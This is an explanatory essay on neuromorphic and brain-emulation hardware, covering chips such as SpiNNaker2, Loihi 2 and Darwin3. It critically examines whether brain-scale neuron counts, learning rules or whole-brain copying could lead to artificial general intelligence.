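# Brain-emulation hardware and whether it leads to general intelligence

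## Brain-building machines and three ways they might lead to general intelligence

Brain-emulation hardware is computing equipment used to reproduce part of how a nervous system works. Some projects design neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate features of nervous systems, such as the pulses by which neurons signal and the placement of memory beside processing. Others run model neurons as software on ordinary supercomputers. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (Indiveri and Liu, 2015) traces the neuromorphic idea to the American engineer Carver Mead in the late 1980s and reports that only a few laboratories worked on it for about two decades. Then companies joined in and the machines grew. The largest now have room for billions of model neurons.

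The builders of these machines disagree about what they are for. Some present them as steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and perform most intellectual tasks at least as well as a human. Others hope to copy an existing brain, and still others want a laboratory instrument for neuroscience or just a computer that uses less electricity. All of these builders start from a model of a neuron, usually a very simple one.

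### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives electrical signals from other neurons and sometimes sends one of its own. Most neurons signal with spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses, so the information lies in when and how often the cell fires. A spike runs along an output fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where it slightly raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving cell. Synapses vary in strength, and animals learn largely through changes in these strengths.

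Few chip designers try to reproduce the chemistry behind all this. The common substitute is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, meaning a model that treats the cell as a single electrical unit and ignores its branches. Ma, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Darwin3*, describe a Chinese chip that runs a version with an extra term for adaptation, the tendency of a neuron to fire less readily just after it has fired. Without that term the equation is:

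τ · dv/dt = −(v − E) + I/g

if v > θ, then v → v₀

Here v is the voltage across the cell's membrane and E is its resting level. The term −(v − E) is the leak, which makes the voltage fall faster the further it is above rest. I is the current that arrives through the synapses, and the conductance g determines how strongly this current changes the voltage. The time constant τ sets how slowly the charge drains. When v passes the threshold θ, the neuron emits a spike and the voltage drops to the reset value v₀.

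A digital chip cannot run a differential equation directly, so it advances in small steps. With the voltage counted from the resting level, each step multiplies the old voltage by a fixed fraction p, a little below one, and adds whatever input has arrived:

v(t+1) = p · v(t) + input

Suppose, in round numbers, that the time constant is 10 milliseconds and the step is 1 millisecond, so that p is 0.9 and a tenth of the charge leaks away at every step. Each incoming spike adds 8 millivolts, and the threshold is 20 millivolts above rest. A spike at millisecond 1 raises the voltage to 8 millivolts above rest, and by millisecond 11 the leak has brought it down to 2.8. Three spikes then arrive on consecutive steps. The first raises the voltage to 10.8. After a tenth of that leaks away, the second raises it to 17.7. After another leak, the third raises it to 23.9, which is over the threshold, so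 the cell fires and resets to zero.

If the spikes had instead kept coming ten milliseconds apart, the voltage would never have passed 12.3 millivolts, however many spikes followed, and the cell would not have fired. The cell therefore responds to the timing of its inputs as well as their number.

Conventional AI (artificial neural networks, including large language models, trained on graphics processors or similar chips) mostly does without this. A unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs, outputs a continuous number and doesn't carry a voltage from one moment to the next. The units in a spiking neural network communicate by timed pulses instead. Some neuron models are more lifelike than the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses four coupled equations to follow ions across the membrane, which Ma and colleagues say takes a very large amount of computation.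 Other models split the cell into compartments so that its branches can perform their own computations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) ranks neuron models by biological accuracy, placing the leaky integrate-and-fire unit above the units of conventional networks and below neurons with compartments.

### How a neuromorphic chip runs them

An ordinary computer keeps its data in one place and does its arithmetic in another. Processors work much faster than memory can supply them with data, so they spend most of their time idle. Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck. Indiveri and Liu consider the lack of separation between memory and processing the most striking difference between neuromorphic and conventional machines. In a neuromorphic chip, each core has its own small memory next to it, which holds the voltages of the core's neurons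 and the strengths of their synapses. Brains are similar in that they store what they know in the connections between neurons. In *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), Oliver Rhodes, a neuromorphic engineer at the University of Manchester, points out that a brain has no separate working memory area that it loads data from and returns them to.

SpiNNaker shows one way to carry spikes between neurons. The University of Manchester designed the machine to simulate large spiking networks at biological speed, and developed its successor, SpiNNaker2, with the technical university in Dresden. Each processor core advances a batch of neurons by one step at a time, typically a millisecond, as in the example above. If a neuron crosses its threshold, the core sends a packet, a very small message that signals the spike. *SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes how every SpiNNaker2 chip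 has links to six neighbouring chips and a router with configurable tables, which determine which links and cores receive a copy. A receiving core looks up the strength of the synapse in its own memory and adds it to the target neuron's input. The packet needs no time stamp because the cores exchange spikes once a millisecond, and each exchange represents a millisecond in the brain. *SpiNNaker 2* (2019), an earlier paper on the same design, describes this as time modelling itself.

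Engineers call this style of operation event-driven because each spike is an event that triggers work. Rhodes and his colleagues therefore put idle processors to sleep. The term doesn't quite fit SpiNNaker, because its neurons update on a clock whether or not they have received spikes, and only the communication between them is entirely event-driven.

A graphics processor (GPU), by contrast, gets its speed by applying the same operation to large blocks of numbers at once. It works best when the blocks are full, so operators collect inputs into batches before processing them. Intel, which makes the neuromorphic chip Loihi 2, points out that batching delays the handling of live data such as video from a camera. A neuromorphic chip can process each event as it arrives and skip inactive units. This advantage shrinks if most units are active most of the time, and the memory layout also restricts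 which algorithms run well, as Rhodes concedes.

A spiking network still does not need a neuromorphic chip. Indiveri and Liu wrote in 2015 that GPUs were a poor fit for simulating such networks, considering their energy use. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that brain modellers had still moved towards GPUs, and that a single GPU could simulate an insect's entire nervous system.

### Digital and analogue designs

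An analogue chip represents a neuron's voltage with a real voltage in a circuit, rather than with a number in memory as the machines described so far do. The voltage leaks because of the circuit's physics, so no processor has to multiply it by 0.9 to imitate the leak. Transistors that operate at very low voltages respond exponentially to their input, much as the ion channels in a living membrane do. Designers can therefore build some functions of a neuron from a few transistors, sometimes only one, where a digital circuit would need many more. Indiveri and Liu acknowledge that such circuits tend to be slow and imprecise, and that two copies of the same circuit do not behave quite alike.

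Stanford University's Neurogrid and Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS belong to this analogue family. In BrainScaleS, analogue neurons exchange digital spikes and run hundreds of times faster than living ones. Neurogrid's circuits support only one type of neuron, according to Ma and colleagues, so a researcher who wants a different neuron equation needs a different chip.

SpiNNaker instead uses general-purpose ARM processor cores, the kind found in phones. Each first-generation chip has 18 cores, and each board has 48 chips, according to *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019). Users can program almost any neuron model into the cores, but Ma and colleagues say this flexibility makes SpiNNaker slower and less energy-efficient. They were promoting a rival chip, though the trade-off between general and specialised circuits is familiar.

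Loihi 2 and Darwin3 are in between. Both are digital chips with instructions made for spiking neurons. Darwin3 has ten primary instructions, including one that updates the membrane voltage and another that generates spikes. Its nodes form a 24 by 24 grid. One node manages the chip, and the other 575 together run up to 2.35 million neurons. The chip compresses its table of connections because connections use up memory faster than neurons do.

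### The machines

Every machine below that can run a billion neurons or more is digital.

| Machine | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, Manchester | full size by 2019 | about 1% of a human brain | – | – | Real-time simulation of neural networks |
| Hala Point, Intel and Sandia | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 2,600 W at most | Research on more efficient, brain-inspired AI |
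| SpiNNcloud, Dresden | 2025 | up to 5 billion | – | – | Energy-efficient real-time AI; brain simulation |
| Darwin Monkey, Zhejiang | 2025 | over 2 billion | about 100 billion | about 2,000 W | AI, brain research, a step towards AGI |
| SpiNNaker2 system, Leipzig | 2025 | about 0.65 billion | – | – | Drug discovery |
| JUBIS, Jülich | 2026 | about 0.66 billion | – | – | Sparse machine learning and scientific simulation |

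Hala Point consists of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. It is housed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and is meant for large-scale brain-based computing by the laboratory's researchers, according to Sandia's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*. Zhejiang University built Darwin Monkey from 15 servers with 64 Darwin3 chips each. The university reports over 100 million synapses per chip, which comes to roughly 100 billion for all 960 chips.

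The Dresden SpiNNaker2 machine is the largest of these by neuron capacity, the number of model neurons a machine can run, regardless of how they are connected. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) reports 35,000 chips and over five million cores. The NEST Conference abstract *The SpiNNaker2 neuromorphic system for large-scale brain simulation and energy-efficient AI* (2025) puts the capacity at up to 5 billion neurons in real time. Zhejiang University's claim to a world first is that Darwin Monkey was the first machine to pass two billion neurons on *dedicated* neuromorphic chips, a category that excludes SpiNNaker2 because its cores are general-purpose processors.

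No builder appears to have announced a machine larger than SpiNNcloud in 2026. In June, TU Dresden's *Dresden Science Night 2026* (2026) still advertised SpiNNcloud as the world's largest supercomputer of its kind. The year's notable new installation, JUBIS at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, is smaller, with 656,640 cores according to *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026).

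The neuron figures for the SpiNNaker2 machines come from multiplying the number of cores by the number of neurons per core. Hector Gonzalez, who runs the company that sells the machines, used 1,000 neurons per core to explain the Dresden total in eeNews Europe's *World’s largest neuromorphic supercomputer aims at 10bn neurons*. The Dresden machine has 152 cores on a chip, 48 chips on a board, 90 boards in a rack and eight racks, which makes 5.25 million cores and about 5 billion neurons. JUBIS has exactly as many cores as one of those racks, which makes about 0.66 billion neurons. Sandia's SpiNNaker2 machine also fits this ratio, with 175,000 cores for 150 to 180 million neurons in Tom's Hardware's *'Brain-inspired' supercomputer with no GPUs or storage switched on*.

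Silicon Saxony's *SpiNNcloud Expands in Germany with Leipzig University AI and HPC System* (2025) mentions 10.5 billion neurons in its account of the Leipzig sale, which could mislead. By this arithmetic, that number matches the largest configuration in the catalogue, at 1,440 boards, but Leipzig bought about 650,000 cores, or one rack.

### What neuron capacity leaves out

Builders often compare their machines' capacity with that of animal brains. Intel compares Hala Point with the brain of an owl or the cortex of a capuchin monkey, and Zhejiang University says that Darwin Monkey approaches a macaque. These machines are brain-scale only in their number of neurons. An owl can hunt because evolution and its own experience have wired its neurons in a particular way. Hala Point comes with no such wiring, and its users decide what to load. Intel's sentence comparing it with an owl also states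 that the system is not intended for neuroscience modelling.

One of Intel's own tests shows how little a machine's neuron count implies about its intelligence. To measure the machine's efficiency, Intel's engineers fed random noise to a network of 14,784 layers with 2,048 neurons each, about 30 million neurons in all. This is a good way to measure a chip's operations per watt, but the network had no task, and a hundred times as many neurons would not have given it one.

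Neuron counts also make the machines look more like brains than they are, because the machines have far fewer connections per neuron. Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron at full capacity, and Darwin Monkey has about 45. The best-mapped piece of mouse cortex, a cubic millimetre, holds about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which is over 4,000 synapses per neuron. This ratio is rough because many of those synapses belong to fibres that enter the sample from outside. At the mouse cortex's ratio, Hala Point's 1.15 billion neurons would need about 5 trillion synapses, roughly 40 times what it has.

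Hardware made of living cells has the same problem. In August 2026 a group in Singapore presented a server rack with 16 million human neurons grown from stem cells, about as many as a frog's brain contains. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) notes that nobody has published a benchmark for the rack and that it is unclear how much computing it can do. The neurons are as biologically accurate as neurons can be, but they lack the organisation of a frog's brain.

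### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "simulation" from "emulation", though many people use the words as synonyms. They follow a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford. A *simulation* of a brain matches its outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An *emulation* matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

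Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary contains far less information than the writer's brain, so many different inner mechanisms could have produced the same pages, and training on the pages alone cannot identify the right one.

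Because the definition says "at a chosen level", a model can qualify as an emulation without copying every molecule. A model made of point neurons, which leave out the branches of real neurons, could count as an emulation at that level, but it would still fail as a copy if those branches turned out to be important. A model can also qualify while being a poor emulation, because Zanichelli and colleagues treat accuracy as something to measure separately. For a model to count as "whole brain", a term that others use loosely, they require it to include at least 90 percent of the neurons in the original.

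By this standard, the large machines have so far run simulations at most. Zhejiang University reports that Darwin Monkey can simulate the brains of roundworms, zebrafish, mice and macaques at various scales. The macaque simulation cannot be an emulation of the animal's wiring, because that would require a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. Without one, modellers have to fill in the connections from statistics or at random.

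### Three routes to general intelligence

Such hardware might lead to general intelligence in at least three ways, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Public discussion tends to conflate them, partly because the builders do. For example, Zhejiang University presents Darwin Monkey in a single announcement as hardware for running large AI models, a tool for brain research and a step toward AGI.

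One route is to build a very large spiking network, give it learning rules like those of living synapses, and let it acquire its abilities from experience, without copying anyone's brain. The best-known such rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, changes a synapse's strength according to the order and spacing of the spikes on its two sides, and Darwin3 can run it on the chip. Neuron count does matter for this route, but only if the learning rule is good enough to use the extra neurons. Christian Mayr, who led the design of SpiNNaker2, doubts that anyone has such a rule. He sells a machine that can run detailed models of neurons, so he has no obvious motive to understate their abilities, yet he told the Leipziger Zeitung (2025) that no existing algorithm can train them as effectively as engineers train current AI models.

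Another route is to copy a brain that is already intelligent. This does not require a learning rule good enough to build a mind from nothing, because the original brain has already done the learning and its tissue holds the results. Researchers record the activity of living neurons, slice and image the brain after death to map its synapses, and then fit a model to both sets of data. The approach depends on whether those data determine how the brain behaves. Neuromorphic chips are optional, since a copy could run on any computer with enough memory and fast enough connections. Without the data, even a machine with room for 86 billion neurons, the usual estimate for a human brain, would not bring researchers closer to a copy.

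The remaining route is to build a cheaper computer for AI of any kind, using only the brain's general principles for saving effort, chiefly keeping memory close to computation and computing only when something happens. Mayr puts SpiNNaker2 in this category. He told the Leipziger Zeitung that his team did not try to emulate individual neurons or synapses, because too much about them remains unknown, and that it took from the brain only principles that work in large computing systems. Intel makes a similar case for Hala Point, based on the rising cost of running AI models.

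The history of SpiNNaker suggests which of these attracts paying customers. The title of its designers' 2019 paper put brain simulation ahead of machine learning. Leipzig bought its SpiNNaker2 system for drug discovery. In October 2026 SpiNNcloud, the Dresden company that sells the machines, dropped the neural reference from its name and became Sparxity, after the sparse computations that its chips handle well. The announcement by Sparxity (2026) still quotes a Jülich scientist who hopes for advances in neuroscience, but the company's next generation of hardware is for running AI models faster and at lower cost. On this route any general intelligence would come from the AI models, and the hardware would provide more computing for the same money, as any cheaper computer does.

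## The case that brain-scale hardware is a step towards general intelligence

People who call these machines steps towards AGI seldom write their argument out. Put into premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Human brains are physical systems, and their physical workings produce general intelligence.
2. What a brain can do depends on its scale (how many neurons and synapses it has), its architecture (how they connect) and its plasticity (how the connections change with experience). It does not depend on living cells as such.
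3. Engineers can build hardware that matches a brain in scale, architecture and plasticity.
4. Such hardware, given the right learning rules and either a body or plenty of data to learn from, will become intelligent too.

The argument has the advantage of starting from a working example, and genetics gives it some support. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits at two bits each, while a human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. The genes therefore cannot list the synapses one by one. They must encode a rough plan, plus rules by which growth and experience fill in the rest. An engineer who found a comparable plan and rules would not need to copy anybody's synapses. Even a short set of instructions can be very hard to find, though, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find these.

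Most of the difficulty comes from the phrase "the right learning rules", which is ambiguous. If it means whatever rules would make the machine intelligent, the last premise is true almost by definition, and the hardware contributes little to the argument. If it means existing rules, such as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the premise is a bold empirical claim. "Architecture" is also ambiguous. It can mean memory placed beside processing, which several chips already have, or the full wiring of a cortex, which none of them has.

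Builders who call brain-scale hardware only a "step" towards general intelligence need to show that it helps, but don't need to defend the whole argument. They still have to explain how it helps, and their explanations differ a good deal.

### De Garis and the CAM-Brain Machine

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born computer scientist, emphasised scale. In the early 1990s, he began a project to build an artificial brain at the ATR research laboratories near Kyoto, and in the title of an early paper he promised a billion neurons by 2001. He did not have a learning rule that could organise so many neurons, so he turned to evolution.

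The Colorado company Genobyte built the CAM-Brain Machine for this purpose. CAM stands for "cellular automata machine", a grid of simple cells that each update according to the states of their neighbours. The machine began with strings of random bits. Each string controlled how the fibres of one small network, or module, grew through a three-dimensional grid. The machine then fed the network a test signal, scored its output against a target that a person had chosen, and bred the next generation from the strings that scored best. It could run tens of thousands of these trials in about a second. Up to about 65,000 modules, with roughly 1,000 neurons each, would form a brain of 75 million neurons. De Garis wanted this brain to control a life-sized robot kitten.

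The machine's design supports the technical papers' claims about speed and capacity. But evolution worked on one module at a time, so people still had to decide what each module should do and how to connect it to the others. A full brain would have needed some 65,000 such decisions, and nobody knew how to make them for a kitten's brain, let alone a person's.

De Garis's forecasts went much further than his papers. In *The Artilect War* (2005) and related essays, he predicted that this century would bring "artilects" (artificial intellects) with abilities far beyond any human's, and that a war over whether to build them would kill billions of people. He based the forecast largely on arithmetic. He estimated that the human brain performs about 10¹⁶ bit operations a second and calculated that a hand-held object with one bit on every atom could perform 10⁴⁰, a trillion trillion times as many.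 These figures measure switching speed, so they support a forecast about intelligence only if ability increases with capacity, and de Garis never had a machine that could test that assumption.

De Garis moved in 2000 to Starlab, a private research institute in Brussels that went bankrupt the following year, and the project ended without a working controller for the robot kitten. He later worked on artificial brains at universities in the United States and China. The project's failure is only weak evidence against the general argument, since the money ran out before anyone had assembled a full brain. Still, the hardware had room for tens of millions of neurons well before the researchers had a good idea of how to use them.

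### SyNAPSE and what DARPA asked for

In 2008 the US military's research agency, DARPA, opened a much better funded programme called SyNAPSE (Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics). According to a popular description, the programme would produce robots whose intelligence would grow with the number of neurons and synapses in their electronic brains. If DARPA had written that, it would have been plainly endorsing the scale premise.

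*SyNAPSE* (2008), by Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's part of the programme, reproduces passages from DARPA's call for proposals. The call sought "a new path forward for creating useful, intelligent machines", and its reasoning concerned architecture and plasticity. DARPA objected that ordinary computers depend on people to write their algorithms, whereas brains learn the relevant features of their surroundings by themselves. It estimated that computers were a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex, real-world environments. Scale was a specification for the electronics. The claim that brain-scale hardware is a step towards general intelligence appears neither in these passages nor in DARPA's own summary, which gives the aim as low-power neuromorphic computers "that scale to biological levels".

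Modha (2008) argued in *IBM Awarded DARPA funding via SyNAPSE Program* that because the mind arises from the brain, reverse-engineering what the brain computes is "perhaps the cheapest and quickest way" to build computers with the mind's versatility. He proposed to find the brain's algorithm first and turn to specific problems later, reversing what he saw as AI researchers' practice of picking a problem and then looking for an algorithm. He thought the time was right because neuroscientists had enough data to form hypotheses, supercomputers could run very large simulations, and nanotechnology might soon match the brain's size and power use.

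Modha also thought scale should be measured in synapses rather than neurons. By his figures, mice and rats have roughly 10,000 times as many synapses as neurons, and neuroscientists suspect that synapses store what an animal has learned. He preferred to call the brain a synaptic network. Counting synapses improves the scale premise but also makes it harder to satisfy, as IBM's chip later showed.

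HRL Laboratories, a Californian contractor that led another SyNAPSE team, used stronger language than DARPA. Its *HRL to Develop Neuromorphic Chip for Intelligent Machines in DARPA’s SyNAPSE Programs* described the company's work as electronics that "simulate the cognitive capabilities of biological intelligence".

The programme aimed for 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Modha (2012), in *1014*, guessed that the synapse figure came from textbook estimates for the human brain. According to Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*, IBM and its partners hoped to fit all this into a shoebox-sized computer that would run on one kilowatt.

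In 2012 IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory first reached brain-scale numbers in software. They simulated IBM's planned chip architecture on one of the world's fastest supercomputers, with 137 trillion synapses and about 530 billion neurons, about six times as many neurons as a human brain has. Modha explained that the network had 77 regions, with long-range connections modelled on those in a macaque brain and probabilistic connections inside each region. Simulating one second of its activity took almost 26 minutes.

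The run therefore had more than enough neurons and a little of the architecture. If scale and a rough wiring plan were sufficient for general intelligence, the run might have been expected to show some sign of it. Modha reported the network's size, speed and dynamics but did not claim it had any abilities. He clarified that his team had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. He wrote that it had tested a computer architecture and had abstracted away the biological detail in favour of usefulness and low cost.

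Two years later, DARPA's *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) announced TrueNorth, a chip with one million neurons and 256 million synapses that ran on less than a tenth of a watt. Ten thousand of these chips would have met the neuron target using about a kilowatt, as the partners had hoped. But Modha preferred to measure scale in synapses, and the chips would have had only 2.6 trillion, about a fortieth of the target.

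By this time DARPA was emphasising energy savings, and its announcement made no claim about general intelligence. DARPA reported that the chip used about a hundredth of the energy of conventional systems on benchmark tests of pattern recognition. Gill Pratt, who by then managed the SyNAPSE programme, talked about drones that could tell threats apart more accurately and soldiers who had to carry heavy batteries. The announcement also suggested that researchers might use the chips to test theories of the brain.

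### Tsinghua University and the Tianjic chip

Contractors used the boldest language in the American programme, whereas researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing referred to AGI in their technical papers. Their 2019 *Nature* paper on the Tianjic chip had a title that began "Towards artificial general intelligence".

The Tianjic team reasoned that researchers approach AGI from two directions, computer science and neuroscience, and that the two kinds of model need incompatible hardware. A chip that could run both would let researchers combine them. This argument had almost nothing to do with scale, and Tianjic has only about 40,000 neurons. To demonstrate the idea, the team put one chip on a riderless bicycle, which kept its balance, avoided obstacles, followed a person and obeyed spoken commands.

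The bicycle is good evidence that one chip can run several kinds of network at once. It is much weaker evidence about general intelligence, because engineers chose a separate job for each network. The Tsinghua argument also depends on the claim that a mixture of conventional and spiking networks can learn things that neither kind can learn alone, and the bicycle's balancing and listening do not test that claim.

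*Research on General-Purpose Brain-Inspired Computing Systems* (Qu, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a later Tsinghua survey, describes the whole field as "oriented to the efficient development of artificial general intelligence". This is a statement of purpose, and the survey's technical proposals are about software. Most neuromorphic chips come with their own programming tools, so a program for one chip won't run on another. The survey proposes a common layer between programs and chips, like the one that lets ordinary software run on different computers. This layer would be useful whether or not AGI follows.

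The survey contains a practical reason to want special hardware. A biological neuron seldom fires more than 100 times a second, while simulators usually advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so usually at most one neuron in a hundred fires in any given step. The spikes go to scattered destinations, and the processors usually have to stay synchronized. Qu and colleagues report that, as a result, adding machines to a cluster of graphics processors brings little extra speed for a spiking network of fixed size. If large spiking networks are a promising route to AGI, researchers need to train and test a great many of them, and suitable chips would speed up the search. Such chips could reasonably be called a step towards AGI in that sense, but the argument assumes that the route is promising.

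The survey's findings on learning rules give the case less support. Qu and colleagues find that many training methods for spiking networks draw on gradient descent, the standard method of conventional AI, which adjusts every connection in the direction that reduces the network's errors. Gradient descent needs outputs that vary smoothly, but a spike is all or nothing. Engineers commonly get around this in one of two ways. They can train a conventional network first and convert it to a spiking one, using a neuron's firing rate to represent the number a conventional unit would have produced. Or they can train the spiking network directly and use a smooth curve in place of the spike when they calculate the corrections.

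Both methods work, but with either one, less of the credit belongs to the brain's design. Plasticity was supposed to be one of the brain's contributions to the argument. If the learning rule comes from conventional AI, the brain has contributed a way of signalling and a chip layout, but not the part that makes a network competent.

In their survey, Qu and colleagues also cite research in which a single neuron, modelled with its branches, had computing power comparable to a conventional network of five to eight layers. If that is right, a machine with as many point neurons (neurons modelled without branches) as a brain does not match the brain's scale in the sense the argument requires.

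### Who called Darwin Monkey a stepping stone to AGI

When Zhejiang University unveiled Darwin Monkey in August 2025, its English announcement called the machine "a stepping stone toward Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", and news reports spread the idea. The university said this was because Darwin Monkey could emulate the brain's reasoning processes while exceeding the brain's raw processing speed.

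It is less clear who at the university holds this view. The announcement credits a translator and two editors and quotes no researcher. Live Science's *China's 'Darwin Monkey' is the world's largest brain-inspired supercomputer* attributes the hope to "the researchers", and its reporter used a machine-translated statement from the team. The engineers may well share the hope, but it is safest to attribute it to the university's publicity. The technical paper on the machine's Darwin3 chip, by Ma and colleagues, bases its case on instructions for spiking neurons, neuron capacity and the compression of connection tables.

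insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* relays a report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and the Hangzhou government's *Chinese researchers build computer that thinks like a monkey* has nearly the same text. Neither mentions AGI, but according to both, Darwin Monkey is the first brain-like computer to combine "advanced thinking abilities" with the ability to see, hear, use language and learn.

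That remarkable claim about a machine seems to have started as a description of the human brain and become one of the computer on its way into the news. Zhejiang University's announcement has a very similar list, with vision, hearing, language, learning and reasoning, but it lists them as abilities of the brain to explain why anyone would want to imitate one.

Zhejiang University, and not only state media, exaggerated what the machine could do. According to the Hangzhou government text, the machine can "preliminarily" simulate animal brains. The university left out "preliminarily" and promised neuroscientists a "high-fidelity platform".

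Half of the university's reason is easy to accept. Electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons, so a machine that reproduced the brain's reasoning could probably run it faster. The other half assumes that the computer does reproduce that reasoning, which is the point in dispute. The announcement's only example of reasoning is a language model based on DeepSeek, and running such a model is no evidence that a computer emulates how brains reason. The comparison with a macaque covers only scale and leaves out the learning that would have to turn scale into intelligence.

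### A version that does not count neurons

Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) make a better academic argument, which starts from what conventional AI lacks. Their long position paper, which grew out of a computational neuroscience course at the University of Georgia, calls for joining neuroscience, AGI research and neuromorphic computing into one programme. The gaps they list in current AI include memory, causal reasoning, adaptability, energy use and embodiment (experience of the world through a body), all of which brains manage. They propose borrowing three of the brain's principles: synapses that keep changing, communication by sparse spikes, and the association of information from different senses.

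Memory is perhaps the clearest example. Engineers usually train a large language model once and then leave its connection strengths fixed. If they later train it on something new, it may lose some of what it knew before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. People keep learning throughout their lives and mostly avoid this. A machine whose synapses changed locally, as its neurons fired, might learn from each day's experience without costly retraining. It would need memory right beside its processors because its synapses would keep changing. This is a reason the hardware itself might matter to ability, and it would apply equally to a machine with a million neurons and one with a billion.

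Shankar and colleagues add an argument from convergence, based on parallels they see between successful features of language models and the workings of the brain. They compare the attention mechanism, by which a model weighs the parts of its input against each other, with processes in the cortex, and they also find counterparts for working memory and memory consolidation. If engineers keep arriving at the brain's solutions, the brain's features that models still lack may be worth copying too.

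Convergence can equally support the opposite conclusion, that general intelligence doesn't require brain-like hardware. The engineers in these examples reached brain-like solutions on graphics processors, without spikes and mostly without consulting neuroscientists, and they might close the remaining gaps in the same way. The parallels are also loose, because two systems can both keep recent information available by entirely different means.

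The paper names four open challenges, and the argument depends on solving three of them: combining spikes with large pretrained models, learning for life without catastrophic forgetting, and uniting language with learning through a body. The fourth is ethical safeguards. The paper is therefore best read as a research agenda. It gives a good reason to try brain-like learning rules on brain-like chips, without claiming that making a chip bigger will make it more intelligent. A critic can accept all of that and still doubt that this approach will lead to AGI.

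### Funding, national programmes and publicity

Builders may also mention AGI for reasons that have nothing to do with premises. SyNAPSE provides some direct evidence of this. In the passages that Modha reprinted, DARPA asked for "revolutionary advances" and specifically excluded research that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements to the existing state of practice", so an applicant who offered a slightly more efficient chip was ineligible. SAM Daily's *Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics (SyNAPSE)* (2008) records an award to HRL of up to $16.2 million, which was enough to be worth some effort. HRL's talk of biological intelligence fits what DARPA had asked for.

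In China the incentive comes from national plans. Qu and colleagues note that the government included brain science and brain-inspired research among its major science projects for 2030 and in its national plan for AI. They also acknowledge grants from the national science foundation in their survey. Live Science reports that the provincial government and the technology company Alibaba jointly created Zhejiang Lab, which helped develop Darwin Monkey. A laboratory in this position has good reason to present one machine as a contribution to both brain research and AI, as Zhejiang University did in its announcement. But this evidence is circumstantial, because no document from either university connects the AGI wording to a grant, and researchers can believe in a goal that their government also funds.

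Incentives also don't explain some of the cases. De Garis told the public that machines like the ones he hoped to build might lead to billions of deaths, which was unlikely to attract sponsors. Modha worked under the same programme as HRL and had the same reasons to impress DARPA, yet he published a clarification that made his largest result sound less exciting. DARPA's 2014 announcement addressed military users, for whom longer battery life was a better selling point.

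The funder's influence is easiest to document in the choice of metrics. When IBM won its contract, Modha thanked DARPA for providing "mission, money, mandate, meaning, motivation, and metrics". One of those metrics was 100 trillion synapses, or 10¹⁴. Four years later, his team ran a network of that size and compared it with DARPA's target, and he used the number as the title of his announcement.

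## The case for copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the search for a learning rule, because the copied brain has already done its learning. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that followed a 2007 workshop at Oxford, proposes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. If the scan captures everything that matters and the computer runs the model correctly, a copy of a chemist's brain will know chemistry and have the same general intelligence as the chemist, including the ability to learn biology.

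The argument doesn't require anybody to understand intelligence. Similarly, someone writing a software emulator for an old games console has to know what each instruction of the console's processor does, but not how any of the games work. A correct emulator will run games its programmer has never seen. For a brain, the equivalent of the instructions is a set of local rules for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how each synapse changes with use. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers might learn all the parts and rules without finding out how they produce intelligence.

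Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers would still need some understanding of the brain. Researchers have to decide which details to record, and they have to know enough about normal brain activity to notice when a model goes wrong. This requires far less understanding than a theory of intelligence would. In 2008 that looked like a clear advantage over AI research, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought had no way to measure how close it was to success. The advantage has since shrunk, because engineers have trained very capable language models without a theory of intelligence either.

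### Recording, mapping and running a brain

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap required three capabilities: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and simulating the model. Their approach relied on inferring from dead tissue both how the brain's parts work and how they connect, and they listed whether this was possible among their main uncertainties. Zanichelli and colleagues, who updated the assessment in 2025, treat recording living brains as a separate capability, alongside mapping the brain's structure and running the model in a body.

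Recordings are necessary because a wiring map can show that one neuron connects to another but not how readily the second one fires. To make them, researchers insert electrodes into living brains or genetically alter neurons so that they glow when active. They use some of the recordings to set the numbers in the model's equations and others to test its predictions. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light and watch how the others respond, which helps show whether one neuron's activity causes another's or only coincides with it.

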